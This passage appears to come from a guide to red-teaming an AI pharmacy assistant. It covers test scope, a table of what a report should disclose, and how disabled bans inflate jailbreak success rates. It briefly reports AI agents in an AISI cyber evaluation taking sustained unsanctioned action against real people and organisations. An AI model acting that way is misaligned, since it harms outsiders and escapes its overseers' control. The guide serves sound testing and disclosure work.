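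The provider's permission to test doesn't cover harm to anyone else. OpenAI reports that AI agents went beyond the scope of an AISI cyber evaluation that began on 25 July 2026. AISI identified 19 events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved a model or models from another company. According to AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. If the pharmacy's assistant can send emails or change orders, the tester should replace those tools with harmless copies before testing it.

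### What a test report must disclose

Readers can't interpret a success rate without the conditions of the test. A report on the pharmacy's assistant might contain these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Date and version | 1 to 12 March; exact versions of the model, filter, instructions and hosting software |
| Requests and variants | 300 dosage questions in ten wordings each; a person checked that the meaning stayed the same |
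| Attempts | Ten per wording, 100 per question, 30,000 in total; the tester fixed these numbers in advance |
| Judge | Name, version and instructions; error rates on 500 answers labelled by people; a person confirmed at least one hit for every question counted as broken |
| Limits in force | 60 messages at once and one more a minute for customers; closure at the fifth flag |
| Exemptions | No limits or bans for the test account; normal risk rating; about 2,700 simulated bans |
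| Results | Success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with confidence intervals; flags before the first success; false refusals on harmless questions |
| Tester's position | Who paid, what inside information the tester had, and who could delay publication |

The entry on exemptions can change the conclusion. Attacks succeeded on 74% of questions within 100 attempts, but with bans switched off. With bans on, one account would succeed on about 40%, and reaching 74% would take about ten accounts. Without that entry, a reader might think that any customer could reach 74%.

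The tester should also publish how many answers were refused, evasive, partial or invalid, so that readers with a stricter definition of harm can recalculate the rate. The wordings that got past the guardrails should go in a private annex for the pharmacy and the provider, who need them to reproduce the failures.
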